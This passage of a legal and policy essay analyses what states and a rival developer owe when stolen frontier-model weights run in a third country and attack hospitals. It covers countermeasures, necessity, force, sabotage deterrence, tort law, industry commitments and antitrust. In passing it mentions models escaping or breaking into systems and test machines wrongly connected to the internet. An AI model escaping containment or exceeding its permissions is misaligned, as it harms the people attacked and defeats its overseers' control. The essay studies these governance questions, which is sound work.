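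If the attack qualifies, the draft articles give C a duty to protect the people on its territory. C must also seek outside help to the extent that the disaster manifestly exceeds its own capacity, so a government that hid the collapse of its hospitals to avoid embarrassment would be in breach. Other states may offer help without being asked. If C asks, they must consider the request quickly and reply. Help can include equipment and services, which would plausibly cover a tool for detecting the copies.

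Outsiders need C's consent to act on its territory, but C may not refuse it arbitrarily. Under this rule, Myanmar's generals would have found it hard to justify obstructing aid after Cyclone Nargis. An arbitrary refusal still does not entitle outsiders to enter without consent, because the Commission defines an assisting state as one that acts with the affected state's consent.

The ban on arbitrary refusal would be most useful against B, since B controls the data centre that E's engineers need to enter. But the ban applies to the state where the disaster takes place, and the patients are in C. C could argue that part of the disaster takes place in B, because the copies are running there and the Commission chose to define a disaster as an event rather than as the disruption that follows. This argument is probably wrong, because the articles are about bringing relief to people in the affected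 state, and nobody in B needs relief.

None of this is binding yet. The United Nations has called a conference in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027 to turn the draft into a treaty, with two more weeks in August if governments need them. Agreement is not certain. The United Nations' *With World Experiencing Increasing Floods, Hurricanes, Droughts, Sixth Committee Debates Framework* records that, at a debate in 2024, Russia said the draft was not a good basis for a convention and should go back to the Commission. Egypt wanted significant revisions, while the Netherlands considered the text useful as non-binding guidelines.

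Even the definition of a disaster could change. Some governments have proposed deleting its reference to mass displacement, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Pacific needs disaster displacement included in treaty* (2026). For AI, the important thing is that the treaty continue to cover disasters of human origin. Negotiators could ensure this without mentioning AI, which might be easier for them.

### Project Sapphire

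In 1994 the United States removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan with the Kazakh government's consent. The operation, called Project Sapphire, shows how much outsiders can do when the state responsible for managing a danger wants their help.

The uranium was left over from a Soviet programme to make submarine fuel and was stored in a poorly protected warehouse at a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan. There was enough for some two dozen nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan, which had been independent for less than two years, told American diplomats about it in 1993. An American engineer tested samples early the next year and confirmed what it was. That October a team of 31 Americans arrived and spent about six weeks packing the uranium into special containers. Military aircraft then flew it to the United States. The US government told Russia beforehand and compensated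 Kazakhstan with money and goods.

A state's valid consent makes lawful what would otherwise violate its sovereignty, as long as the foreign state stays within what was agreed. Because Kazakhstan had consented, the Americans needed neither a finding that it had broken a rule nor approval from the Security Council. No treaty obliged them to act on that consent.

The same route would be open to E if B agreed. E's engineers could enter the data centre, or B could let them shut down the copies remotely. But the operation would achieve less than Sapphire did. Once the uranium had left Kazakhstan, nobody could steal it from there, and the Americans could weigh it to check that they had it all. E could remove every server from the building and still not know whether the thieves had already sent a copy of the model weights elsewhere. Sapphire also took more than a year from the first disclosure to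 the final flight, and the uranium stayed in its warehouse throughout, whereas the thieves could move the weights during the first phone call between B and E.

Another problem is that the helper may gain from the rescue. The United States already had plenty of uranium, so Kazakhstan did not have to worry much about giving it more. But if E recovers the weights of a model more capable than any its own companies have built, it gains something valuable and could keep a copy without anyone noticing. A and D might therefore object to the rescue even if B welcomed it. A sensible agreement would let E's engineers disable the machines without taking the files, or have engineers from several countries watch each other.

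Project Sapphire is a much better guide to the period before a theft, because the dangerous material would all be in one known place, as it was in Kazakhstan. While all the weights are in D's own data centre, A could invite foreign specialists to inspect the security, help improve it or witness the deletion of a model that D can't protect.

### Pressure that breaks no rule

In international law, *retorsion* is an unfriendly act that breaches no obligation, such as expelling diplomats or ending voluntary aid. E may use it against D at any time, without anyone's consent and without showing that A broke the law or that anyone was harmed.

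In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice found that none of the economic pressure applied by the United States breached the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The United States had stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut imports of Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent and then imposed a complete trade embargo. But the Court found that the embargo violated a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. E may therefore refuse to sell chips to D unless E has promised otherwise.

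World Trade Organization rules, which bind many governments, forbid most export restrictions. They make an exception for action that a state considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in an emergency in international relations. A panel held in 2019 that a state's own declaration of such an emergency is not enough, and that judges may review whether one exists. A campaign of attacks on foreign hospitals would probably qualify, but a general worry about D's security might not.

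China, Russia and 26 other countries take a much stricter view of economic pressure. Their joint statement at the UN in October 2026 called unilateral coercive measures unlawful and an interference in other countries' internal affairs (Global Times, *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN*, 2026). The Nicaragua judgment contradicts them if they mean that every refusal to trade is unlawful. However, the statement shows that E should expect a dispute, and a government that considers the chip controls illegal may be less willing to help find the copies.

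E may have a more direct way to help if a cloud company from E owns the servers in B. E can order the company to stop serving the thieves, and the company can disconnect them through its usual controls. Governments already claim similar powers. Under a 2018 law, for example, American courts can require the country's companies to hand over data they store abroad. B could object that E was regulating events on B's territory, and B's law might forbid the company to comply. But the order is much safer legally than a remote attack, because E's agents would not have broken into anything. E has no clear duty to give the order.

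#### Access to the European market

The European Union can put pressure on a foreign developer by restricting access to the EU market. Its AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it from the EU market. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

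The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to protect those models adequately against cyberattacks and to report serious incidents. If D sells a model in Europe and leaves the weights badly guarded, the Commission can act before anyone steals them, without having to show that A failed as a regulator. The Commission may use this power when necessary and appropriate, but C could not insist that it do so.

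The power has less effect on a model that D never put on the market, like those that broke into Hugging Face, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Withdrawing D's product from sale also wouldn't stop a thief in B from running the stolen copy. But as long as D does business in Europe, the Commission can threaten its income, which gives D a reason to guard its models and to cooperate if it loses one.

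### Switching off the copies without B's consent

Suppose B refuses to act and no company from E owns the servers, but C's engineers have found a way to get into them over the internet and stop the copies. Would it be lawful for C to do so?

C's action may not break any rule. Britain's position is that international law prohibits coercive intervention in another state's affairs but has no specific rule against violating its sovereignty in cyberspace. On that view, C could probably stop a few programs on rented machines without needing an excuse. France, by contrast, considers that an unauthorised intrusion into its computer systems can violate its sovereignty. Britain also doubts that states such as B have a specific duty of diligence in cyberspace, so its approach weakens C's legal claim against B while making it easier for C to act on its own.

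C has some support in state practice. In 2019 the French police took over a server controlling Retadup, malware that had infected some 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America, and used it to make the malware delete itself. They did not first get the consent of every country concerned, and no government is known to have protested. But silence is weak evidence of what the law allows, particularly when the operation helped the countries that stayed silent. The French also worked through a server on their own territory, whereas C would be breaking into one in B.

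If the shutdown does violate B's rights, C needs a legal justification. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility contain two that might apply, countermeasures and necessity.

#### Countermeasures

Under Articles 49 to 54, a state may suspend only obligations that it owes to the state in breach, and its countermeasures must be reversible as far as possible. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. The injured state must normally announce its countermeasures in advance, offer to negotiate and call on the other state to stop, though it may take urgent measures to preserve its rights. It must end the countermeasures when the breach ends.

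Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), Hungary had abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river's water for its own use. The International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary was in breach but held that Czechoslovakia's response was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

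If B has received good evidence of the attacks and does nothing, C can argue that B is breaching its duty not to let others use its territory to harm C. Stopping programs that are killing patients would then easily be proportionate, unless it also disabled something that people in B depended on. C could skip the advance notice on grounds of urgency, since the thieves might hear about the notice. Blocking the copies' connections would be safer than erasing the copies, because B could reverse a block later.

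Countermeasures are meant to persuade B to do its duty, but a remote shutdown does the job for B. C could answer that the intrusion also shows B what will happen if it continues to do nothing. That argument is a little artificial, but rejecting it would be odd, because the law would then favour putting pressure on B in some unrelated field over an act that stops the harm.

If B is trying its best, or doesn't yet know about the copies, it has committed no breach and C has no right to take countermeasures against it. A's negligence doesn't change this, because A's breach entitles C to suspend only the obligations it owes A. C acts at its own risk, so if it has misidentified the servers, or B turns out to have been diligent, the intrusion is itself a wrongful act.

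It is much less certain that E may do the same on C's behalf. B owes its duty to C, so E is not an injured state. Even when a duty is owed to all states, Article 54 leaves open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures. Estonia's president said in 2019 that states could take countermeasures to support the victim of a cyber operation. France rejected the idea that year, and Canada said in 2022 that it had not seen enough state practice to support it. Estonia's view would help small countries, which may lack the skill to respond alone, but it could also lead powerful states to appoint themselves enforcers of other states' rights.

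E can avoid most of this dispute by giving C the tools and advice it needs to carry out the shutdown itself. Sharing a tool with C breaches no duty that E owes B, and if C's countermeasure is lawful, E is not helping anyone break the law.

#### Necessity

C can plead necessity under Article 25 even if B has done nothing wrong. C would have to show that breaking into the servers was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger, and that doing so would not seriously damage an essential interest of B or of the international community. C cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger.

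Hungary relied on necessity in the Danube case, claiming the dams threatened its drinking water and environment. The Court accepted that these were essential interests, but it found the dangers too uncertain and distant and said Hungary had other ways of dealing with them.

The Torrey Canyon, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, is a more encouraging precedent for C. After attempts to save the ship failed, the British air force bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil before it reached the coast. The wreck was outside British waters, and Britain had no quarrel with Liberia, yet no government protested. The International Law Commission later treated the bombing as an example of necessity. A 1969 convention also allows coastal states to act against such wrecks on the high seas. The comparison is imperfect because the ship was not on another state's territory, whereas C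 would be interfering with computers inside B.

C's case for necessity is strongest when patients are dying and B can't stop the copies, because the danger is then certain and present and the interest is clearly essential. Outdated software in C's hospitals probably would not count as a substantial contribution to the danger. The hard part is proving that C had no other way to protect the patients. Necessity fails if disconnecting the hospitals' networks would have protected them, or if B could have shut down the machines within the hour. C must also know what else is running on those servers, since stopping a city's ambulance service in B would defeat the argument. Even if the argument succeeds, C may have to compensate B for the damage.

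Necessity therefore covers the case where countermeasures are least useful, when B has done nothing wrong and the attack continues. E could also invoke it if the copies threatened E's own population or the whole world. If they threaten only C, E would have to claim C's interest as its own, and it would do better to let C act. But the excuse suits a single emergency better than a long campaign, because C has to show that it had no alternative each time the copies move to a new country.

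Countermeasures and necessity at most permit C and E to act. Neither doctrine would require E to break into the servers, even if E were the only state able to do it.

### Force

Bombing the data centre would be a use of force, which Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits. A remote operation can also count as force if its scale and effects resemble those of an attack with conventional weapons. Making the building's power supply explode would meet that test, but stopping some programs probably would not. Neither countermeasures nor necessity can excuse force. To use it, C or E would need the Security Council's authorisation or a right of self-defence.

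#### The Security Council

The Council can act once it finds a threat to the peace, a broader category than the four crimes covered by the responsibility to protect. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although the outbreak involved no attack. It could make the same finding about an escaped model, even if the escape was an accident and B had broken no rule.

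The Council can also act without using force. Article 41 of the Charter mentions interrupting "other means of communication", so the Council could order all states to cut the networks carrying the attack. Its binding decisions can also require states to do what they were previously only permitted to do. If it ordered every state to deny computing power to the thieves, E would have to comply, whatever its connection to the attackers. The Council has imposed general duties of this sort before, as in 2004, when it required all states to adopt controls to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups.

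Any permanent member of the Security Council that hosts the copies or the developer can veto a decision. Whether the Council has a duty to act is disputed, and C can't compel it to act in any case.

#### Self-defence

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A cyber operation that kills many patients could be an armed attack, because its effects would resemble those of a bombing, but theft of medical records would not be. C could respond to an armed attack with necessary and proportionate force, and E could join if C declared itself under attack and asked for E's help.

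An attack that no human ordered is harder to judge, and no court has ruled on the question. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice considered whether attacks on shipping had been aimed specifically at the United States. That suggests an armed attack has to be intended. If so, a model that escaped by accident and damaged hospitals would not give C a right of self-defence, however many people died. C could reply that the right exists to save lives, and that patients' deaths are just as serious when nobody intended them.

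The thieves in the invented case do intend the attack, but they are private criminals in a state that did not send them. In a 2004 advisory opinion, the Court described self-defence as a response to an armed attack by one state against another. In 2005 it avoided deciding whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Several governments, led by the United States, support the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a victim state may use force on another state's territory if that state will not or cannot stop the attackers itself. The United States relied on this doctrine in September 2014 to justify strikes against Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent, and Australia, Canada and Turkey later made similar arguments.

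The 2001 report on the responsibility to protect used "unwilling or unable" to describe when outsiders have a responsibility to help, whereas in the law of self-defence the phrase is supposed to describe when the victim may use force.

Mexico, Brazil and other governments have objected to the doctrine, arguing that the Charter contains no such exception and that powerful states would be judging the competence of weaker ones. The word "unable" is the most troubling part, because B could lack engineers capable of finding the copies, ask everyone for help, and still be bombed by the state it was trying to assist. Supporters answer that the victims of an attack should not have to die because their neighbour is weak. This argument has real moral force, but the doctrine is still too contested for C to treat as settled law.

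Self-defence might make little difference for a lost model, because it permits only the force needed to stop the attack. If C can stop the copies remotely, it doesn't need to bomb anything. If the thieves can move the copies faster than C can find the buildings that house them, bombing will not end the attack. Force would make sense only if the copies depended on one large data centre that nobody could disconnect. That is possible with a very large model, since specialised hardware is scarce, but C would need good evidence of it before striking.

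### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states will attack each other's AI projects well before any model escapes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the only state with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to dominate every other state. Rivals who feared this would sabotage a state's project before it succeeded, starting with covert cyberattacks and if necessary going as far as strikes on data centres. Since every major power would know this, none would make a reckless attempt to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and they want governments to make it more stable by, for example, agreeing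 what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats the central claim as a forecast of how great powers will behave, which seems a fair reading. Critics doubt the forecast. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a government may not know how close a foreign laboratory is to superintelligence, so it could strike too early or too late. A developer can spread its training over several sites or restart from a saved copy. A nuclear power may also not show restraint after an attack destroys one of its data centres.

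Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that states would be tempted to sabotage each other in any case, and that the right stabilising measures could turn that temptation into deterrence. This is a reasonable answer to people who think the proposal invites attacks, but it is less convincing about false alarms, because deterrence works badly if a government can't tell whether its rival has done what it is trying to deter.

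The proposal has a weak legal basis. A rival that is merely training a powerful model has usually broken no obligation, so there is nothing to take countermeasures against. Necessity requires an imminent danger and no other way to avert it, and Hungary's failure in the Danube case shows how strictly a court may apply those conditions. Self-defence requires an armed attack or, on a wider view that many governments accept, an imminent one. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, saying that Iraq would use it to make weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. The threat from a data centre that might one day produce superintelligence is even less certain.

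The UN Charter prohibits threatening force as well as using it, and the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat is illegal if carrying it out would be. A published policy of bombing rivals' data centres would therefore be hard to defend even before any strike. Covert cyber sabotage that causes no physical damage is less likely to count as a use of force, though it may still violate sovereignty.

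So the proposal is a strategy, and its main claim could be correct even if every act of sabotage were illegal, because states sometimes break the law when they think their survival depends on it. But a prediction that E would attack D's project does not establish that E has a right to do so, let alone a duty.

The strategy also does little about a model that somebody has already stolen. Striking D's data centre after the theft would leave the copies in B running, and would destroy the logs and computing power that D might use to find them. In a more relevant part of the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, partly by guarding weights and tracking advanced chips. States can do most of that on their own territory, or by agreement, without attacking anyone.

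## What other developers owe when a rival fails

Developer R, the rival with the only tool that detects the stolen copies, is not a state, so the rules discussed so far hardly apply to it. Whether companies have any duties under international law is disputed. But R must obey the ordinary law of the countries where it does business. For harm to strangers, that mainly means tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully injured them.

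### No general duty to rescue

In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, someone who sees a stranger in danger normally has no legal duty to help, however easy it would be. Pennsylvania's highest court applied this rule harshly in *Yania v. Bigan* (1959). Joseph Yania, a coal mine operator, drowned after jumping into a trench full of water while visiting another operator, John Bigan. Yania's widow claimed that Bigan taunted him into jumping and then did nothing to save him. The court held that even if this was true, Bigan had only a moral obligation to rescue him, because he was not legally responsible for putting Yania in danger.

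One argument for the rule is that most disasters have many bystanders, and a court would struggle to explain why one should pay and the others should not. This argument would protect most AI companies, but it is a weak defence for R because only R has a detector.

French and German criminal law is stricter and punishes people who fail to help someone in danger when they could have done so safely. These laws mainly concern people who come across an accident or a crime, and a court probably would not apply them to a company that refuses to send software to hospitals abroad.

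Common-law courts also make exceptions. A defendant may have to act if it has a special relationship with the victim or with whoever is causing the harm, if its own conduct created the danger, or if it undertook to help and others relied on it. D can be liable without any of these exceptions. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure people through their own activities, which for a developer include storing its models. C's patients could sue D for carelessly losing the model, but they would usually need an exception to sue R.

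### Four ways R might be involved

Suppose R merely knows that D's security is weak, perhaps because an engineer has moved from D to R. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the best-known case on special relationships, a patient told his psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later did. California's highest court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That duty came from the therapist's relationship with his patient, and R has no comparable relationship with the thieves or with D. R is therefore allowed to keep quiet about D's weak security. Building a detector doesn't change this, although R might owe more to any hospitals in C that pay it for security.

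R faces more legal risk if it found the weakness while testing D's model. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, evaluated each other's publicly released models in 2025, according to Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), an article by an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk. The relevant exception is for undertakings. In *Indian Towing* (1955), a barge ran aground, allegedly because the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse had gone out. The US Supreme Court said that the Coast Guard did not have to provide a lighthouse, but once sailors relied on the light, the Coast Guard had to take care to keep it working or warn them that it had failed. Similarly, the Supreme Court of Illinois held in 1964 that an insurer that had carelessly inspected a building site could be liable to workers hurt when a hoist fell.

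If R agreed to test D's security, found a serious hole and forgot to tell D, and D skipped its own tests because it trusted R, the patients would have a reasonable claim against R. Their claim would be much weaker if R had tested D's public product for its own purposes and promised nothing. In either case, R's duty would be to test properly, which is much narrower than a duty to rescue people after a theft.

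This creates a bad incentive, because R can avoid the risk of liability by never testing D's model. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood dangers in their own models, even though society relies on them to do so. The incentive is probably worse with a rival's model, since R gains less from finding the problem.

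If R and D share an evaluation contractor, the contractor may know about a weakness at D that R does not. A court would not normally treat R as knowing what the contractor learned in confidence from another client, and companies are not usually liable for an independent contractor's mistakes. The contractor is more exposed to liability than R because it undertook to do the testing. A fault in the contractor's own methods is harder to deal with. If Anthropic had not discovered that Irregular's supposedly offline machines were connected to the internet, another client with the same set-up could have had the same accident. A client that discovers such a fault must correct its own tests, but tort law probably doesn't require it to warn the contractor's other clients. Contracts could require these warnings, and a clause allowing the contractor to pass them on would be easy to add.

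R is most exposed if its own published work made the theft worse. If R had released a program that removes a model's safeguards, and the thieves used it on the copies, R would have helped create the danger. The question would be whether it should have foreseen the misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that repeated warnings from experts and companies make serious misuse of AI easier to foresee, though they note that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse.

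R's duty might also continue after publication. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of American case law, someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to reduce it, even if the conduct was not careless. A driver who blamelessly hits a deer, for example, may have to warn other motorists about the carcass in the road. If R's program is keeping the attack going, reasonable care could well include using the detector. This is the best tort argument for making R act, but no court has yet applied it to an AI developer.

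A legal claim against R would be harder to make if R had published a research paper instead of a program. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. Six years later, another appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. An ordinary paper on AI security is much closer to the encyclopedia.

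Tort law is also slow. It can make R pay years after the attack, but C's hospitals need the detector immediately.

The clearest legal duty that D's failure creates for R concerns R's own models. Once R knows how D's model escaped, it can hardly claim that a similar escape from its own lab was unforeseeable. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure, which is a good example of what reasonable care requires of a competitor.

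### Frontier AI statutes

Laws written for frontier AI do little to change R's position, because they make each developer responsible for its own models. Under the EU's AI Act, R would have duties for D's model only if R became a provider of it, for instance by modifying it heavily and selling the result.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, contains a possible exception. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving its own models to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If a developer discovers an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and this second rule does not say that the incident must involve the developer's own models. Read literally, the rule might oblige R to report the attack on the hospitals, though the more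 natural reading is that it only shortens the deadline for a developer's own incidents. R may still report D's lost model voluntarily, because the emergency office must also accept reports from the public. Even under the literal reading, R would only have to make a report and would not have to share its detector.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under Principle 13, companies should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harms and address any that occur. They should also try to prevent or reduce harm that is "directly linked to their operations, products or services by their business relationships", even if they did not contribute to it. This last expectation goes further than tort law usually does.

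A company linked to harm in this way should use its *leverage*, meaning its ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. If it has too little leverage, it should try to get more, perhaps by offering incentives or working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship.

This requires little of R if R and D are only competitors. Business relationships include partners, suppliers and customers, but a rival is normally none of these, and R's detector does not change that. John Ruggie, who drafted the Principles, rejected the idea that influence alone makes a company responsible. He argued in 2008 that companies would then be responsible for harm they had nothing to do with, simply because they might be able to do something about it. Hakimi has similar objections to basing a state's duties on its capacity.

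However, AI companies often do business with their competitors. Amazon and Microsoft develop their own models and also supply computing power to other developers. If R runs the data centre where D trains its models, R should press D to guard the weights properly, if necessary by threatening not to renew the contract. If the thieves rent machines from R, R should cut them off.

The Principles would also treat the four kinds of involvement differently. Merely knowing about D's weakness would not link R to the attack. A joint testing agreement might be a business relationship, but R's link to the attack would still be slight unless the tests had missed or concealed the weakness. The shared contractor is R's business partner, so R should use its contract to get bad practices corrected, but the contractor's work for D is not part of R's operations. If R's published program helped the thieves,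 R may have contributed to the harm. If so, it should stop contributing and help repair the harm.

These expectations are not law, and the Principles expressly create no new obligations under international law. A company that ignores them may face bad publicity or a complaint to one of the national contact points that promote the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which include similar standards. A contact point can offer to mediate, but it cannot make R hand over anything.

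### What developers have promised one another

Leading developers have made several public promises that might seem relevant when a rival fails. None of them commits R to help C.

The clearest promise to help a competitor is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause as a way to advance safety instead of racing.

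The clause in OpenAI's charter was meant for a rival that is succeeding. D has just lost a dangerous model, so it would struggle to qualify as safety-conscious. OpenAI would decide whether it did, and Felstead points out that the charter contains no measurable criteria for that decision.

It is also unclear whether the promise still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out a new list of principles for OpenAI without any such clause. Altman expects only that there will be periods when the company needs to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. But Altman did not mention or withdraw the charter, which was still on the company's website in June.

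Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A warning that thieves were trying to get D's weights would easily fall within that scope.

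The agreement is voluntary. It makes sharing easier and safer, but it does not appear to oblige members to share any particular warning. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged information about security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The Forum also planned a pilot with developers that are not members.

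The agreement would be less useful to C, because so far only members receive the information. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, members may use it only for specified safety and security purposes. These include improving systems that detect misuse, so R could use what it learned from D to build the detector. It is less clear whether R could then give the detector to a hospital, particularly if the detector revealed confidential information about D's model. The Forum expects the affected developer to lead the response to an incident, with outside help where necessary. This is sensible unless that developer is the one that has failed.

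In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter article by thezvi, reproduces the companies' endorsements. Anthropic wrote that it supported the petition, which its chief executive had signed. OpenAI wrote that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Neither company promised to slow down or to help a rival or its victims.

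**Embedded evaluators.** In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. They would check safety practices and report incidents as they happened. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. This is the most concrete of the recent promises, but each company's promise covers only its own laboratory. If R had made the same promise, it would have to let evaluators into its own laboratory, but the promise would not require it to lend them to D.

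Such a promise could still help outsiders, because someone other than D might notice that D had lost control. It could also create a real version of the shared contractor. If one organisation had staff inside both R and D, it might be the first to see that they shared a weakness, and its confidentiality terms would determine whether it could tell them.

Voluntary practices can also acquire legal force indirectly. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. If most developers gave outside evaluators access and shared warnings, a developer that did neither would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care with its own models. These customs would not give it a duty to rescue the victims of another developer's model.

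### Competition law

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working with competitors on safety will attract scrutiny from competition regulators. That concern is a good reason to be careful about some kinds of cooperation, but it doesn't justify withholding the detector.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. If R gives C's hospitals its detector, it makes no agreement with a competitor to restrain trade. Warning D about an attack is nearly as safe. American regulators said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats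 was unlikely to raise competition concerns if properly designed. Felstead adds that a 2015 statute exempts some such sharing, though he would like Congress to cover AI explicitly.

Joint pauses are much riskier. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose one in *Coordinated Pausing*. If tests showed that D's model had a dangerous capability, D would stop work on it and tell other developers, who would pause work on similar models until the danger had been investigated. In the mildest version, each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In stronger versions, companies agree to pause together, an auditor they all use triggers the pause, or the law requires it.

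Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) shows that the features that would make a pause work also make it legally dangerous. A company that pauses alone is legally safe because it has agreed with nobody, but its rivals can overtake it. Once companies commit themselves, verify each other's compliance and punish defectors, they have a detailed agreement to limit output. They also cannot count on safety as a defence. In a 1978 case, engineers argued that competitive bidding for their services would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

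Felstead thinks that even carrying out OpenAI's promise to assist a rival could be illegal. OpenAI could legally stop competing on its own, but assisting the rival would normally require the rival's consent, which would create an agreement between the two companies that takes a competitor off the market. For the same reason, R should be careful about the conditions it attaches to its help. "We will find your copies if you secure the model first" is easy to defend, but "We will find your copies if you stop training new models" looks more like an attempt to remove a competitor.

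R could also organise other companies to stop dealing with D until it improves its security, but an agreement to do so would be legally risky. In 1941 the Supreme Court condemned a group of dress designers who had jointly boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs. It held that even if the copying was unlawful, the designers were not entitled to police it together. Each of D's suppliers can still decide on its own to leave.

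AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The term "moat-digging" comes from Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, who suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under the previous administration, sees no need for an exemption because the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of its panel of competition experts opposed a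 formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

Guidance seems the better answer for the help C needs, because sharing a detector or a warning is probably already lawful and companies mostly need reassurance. It would do less for a joint pause, because private plaintiffs and state governments can also sue and don't have to follow federal guidance, and private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at certain danger levels, since developers who stop to obey the law are not conspiring, but he doesn't expect Congress to pass one soon.

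### Must R take up the slack?

Tort law would probably let R withhold its detector unless R had helped create the danger or undertaken to help, and the voluntary promises do not require R to share it either. The moral case for making R act is stronger.

Philosophers discuss a closely related problem called *taking up the slack*. Suppose two adults pass a pond where two children are drowning. Each adult could easily save both, but a fair division would be one child each. One adult walks away, and the other saves one child. Must the adult who stayed save the second child too?

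In *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011), David Miller argued that people who have done their fair share do not owe it as a matter of justice to do what others leave undone. They may have humanitarian reasons to do more, and we may admire them if they do, but others cannot demand it of them in the same way. His main worries are that such a duty would unfairly make conscientious people do extra work because others shirk, and that it would misplace responsibility. An adult who walks away from a child in danger still owes the child a rescue, and should not be treated as just part of the circumstances. Miller later applied this view to countries that have taken in their fair share of refugees while others refuse.

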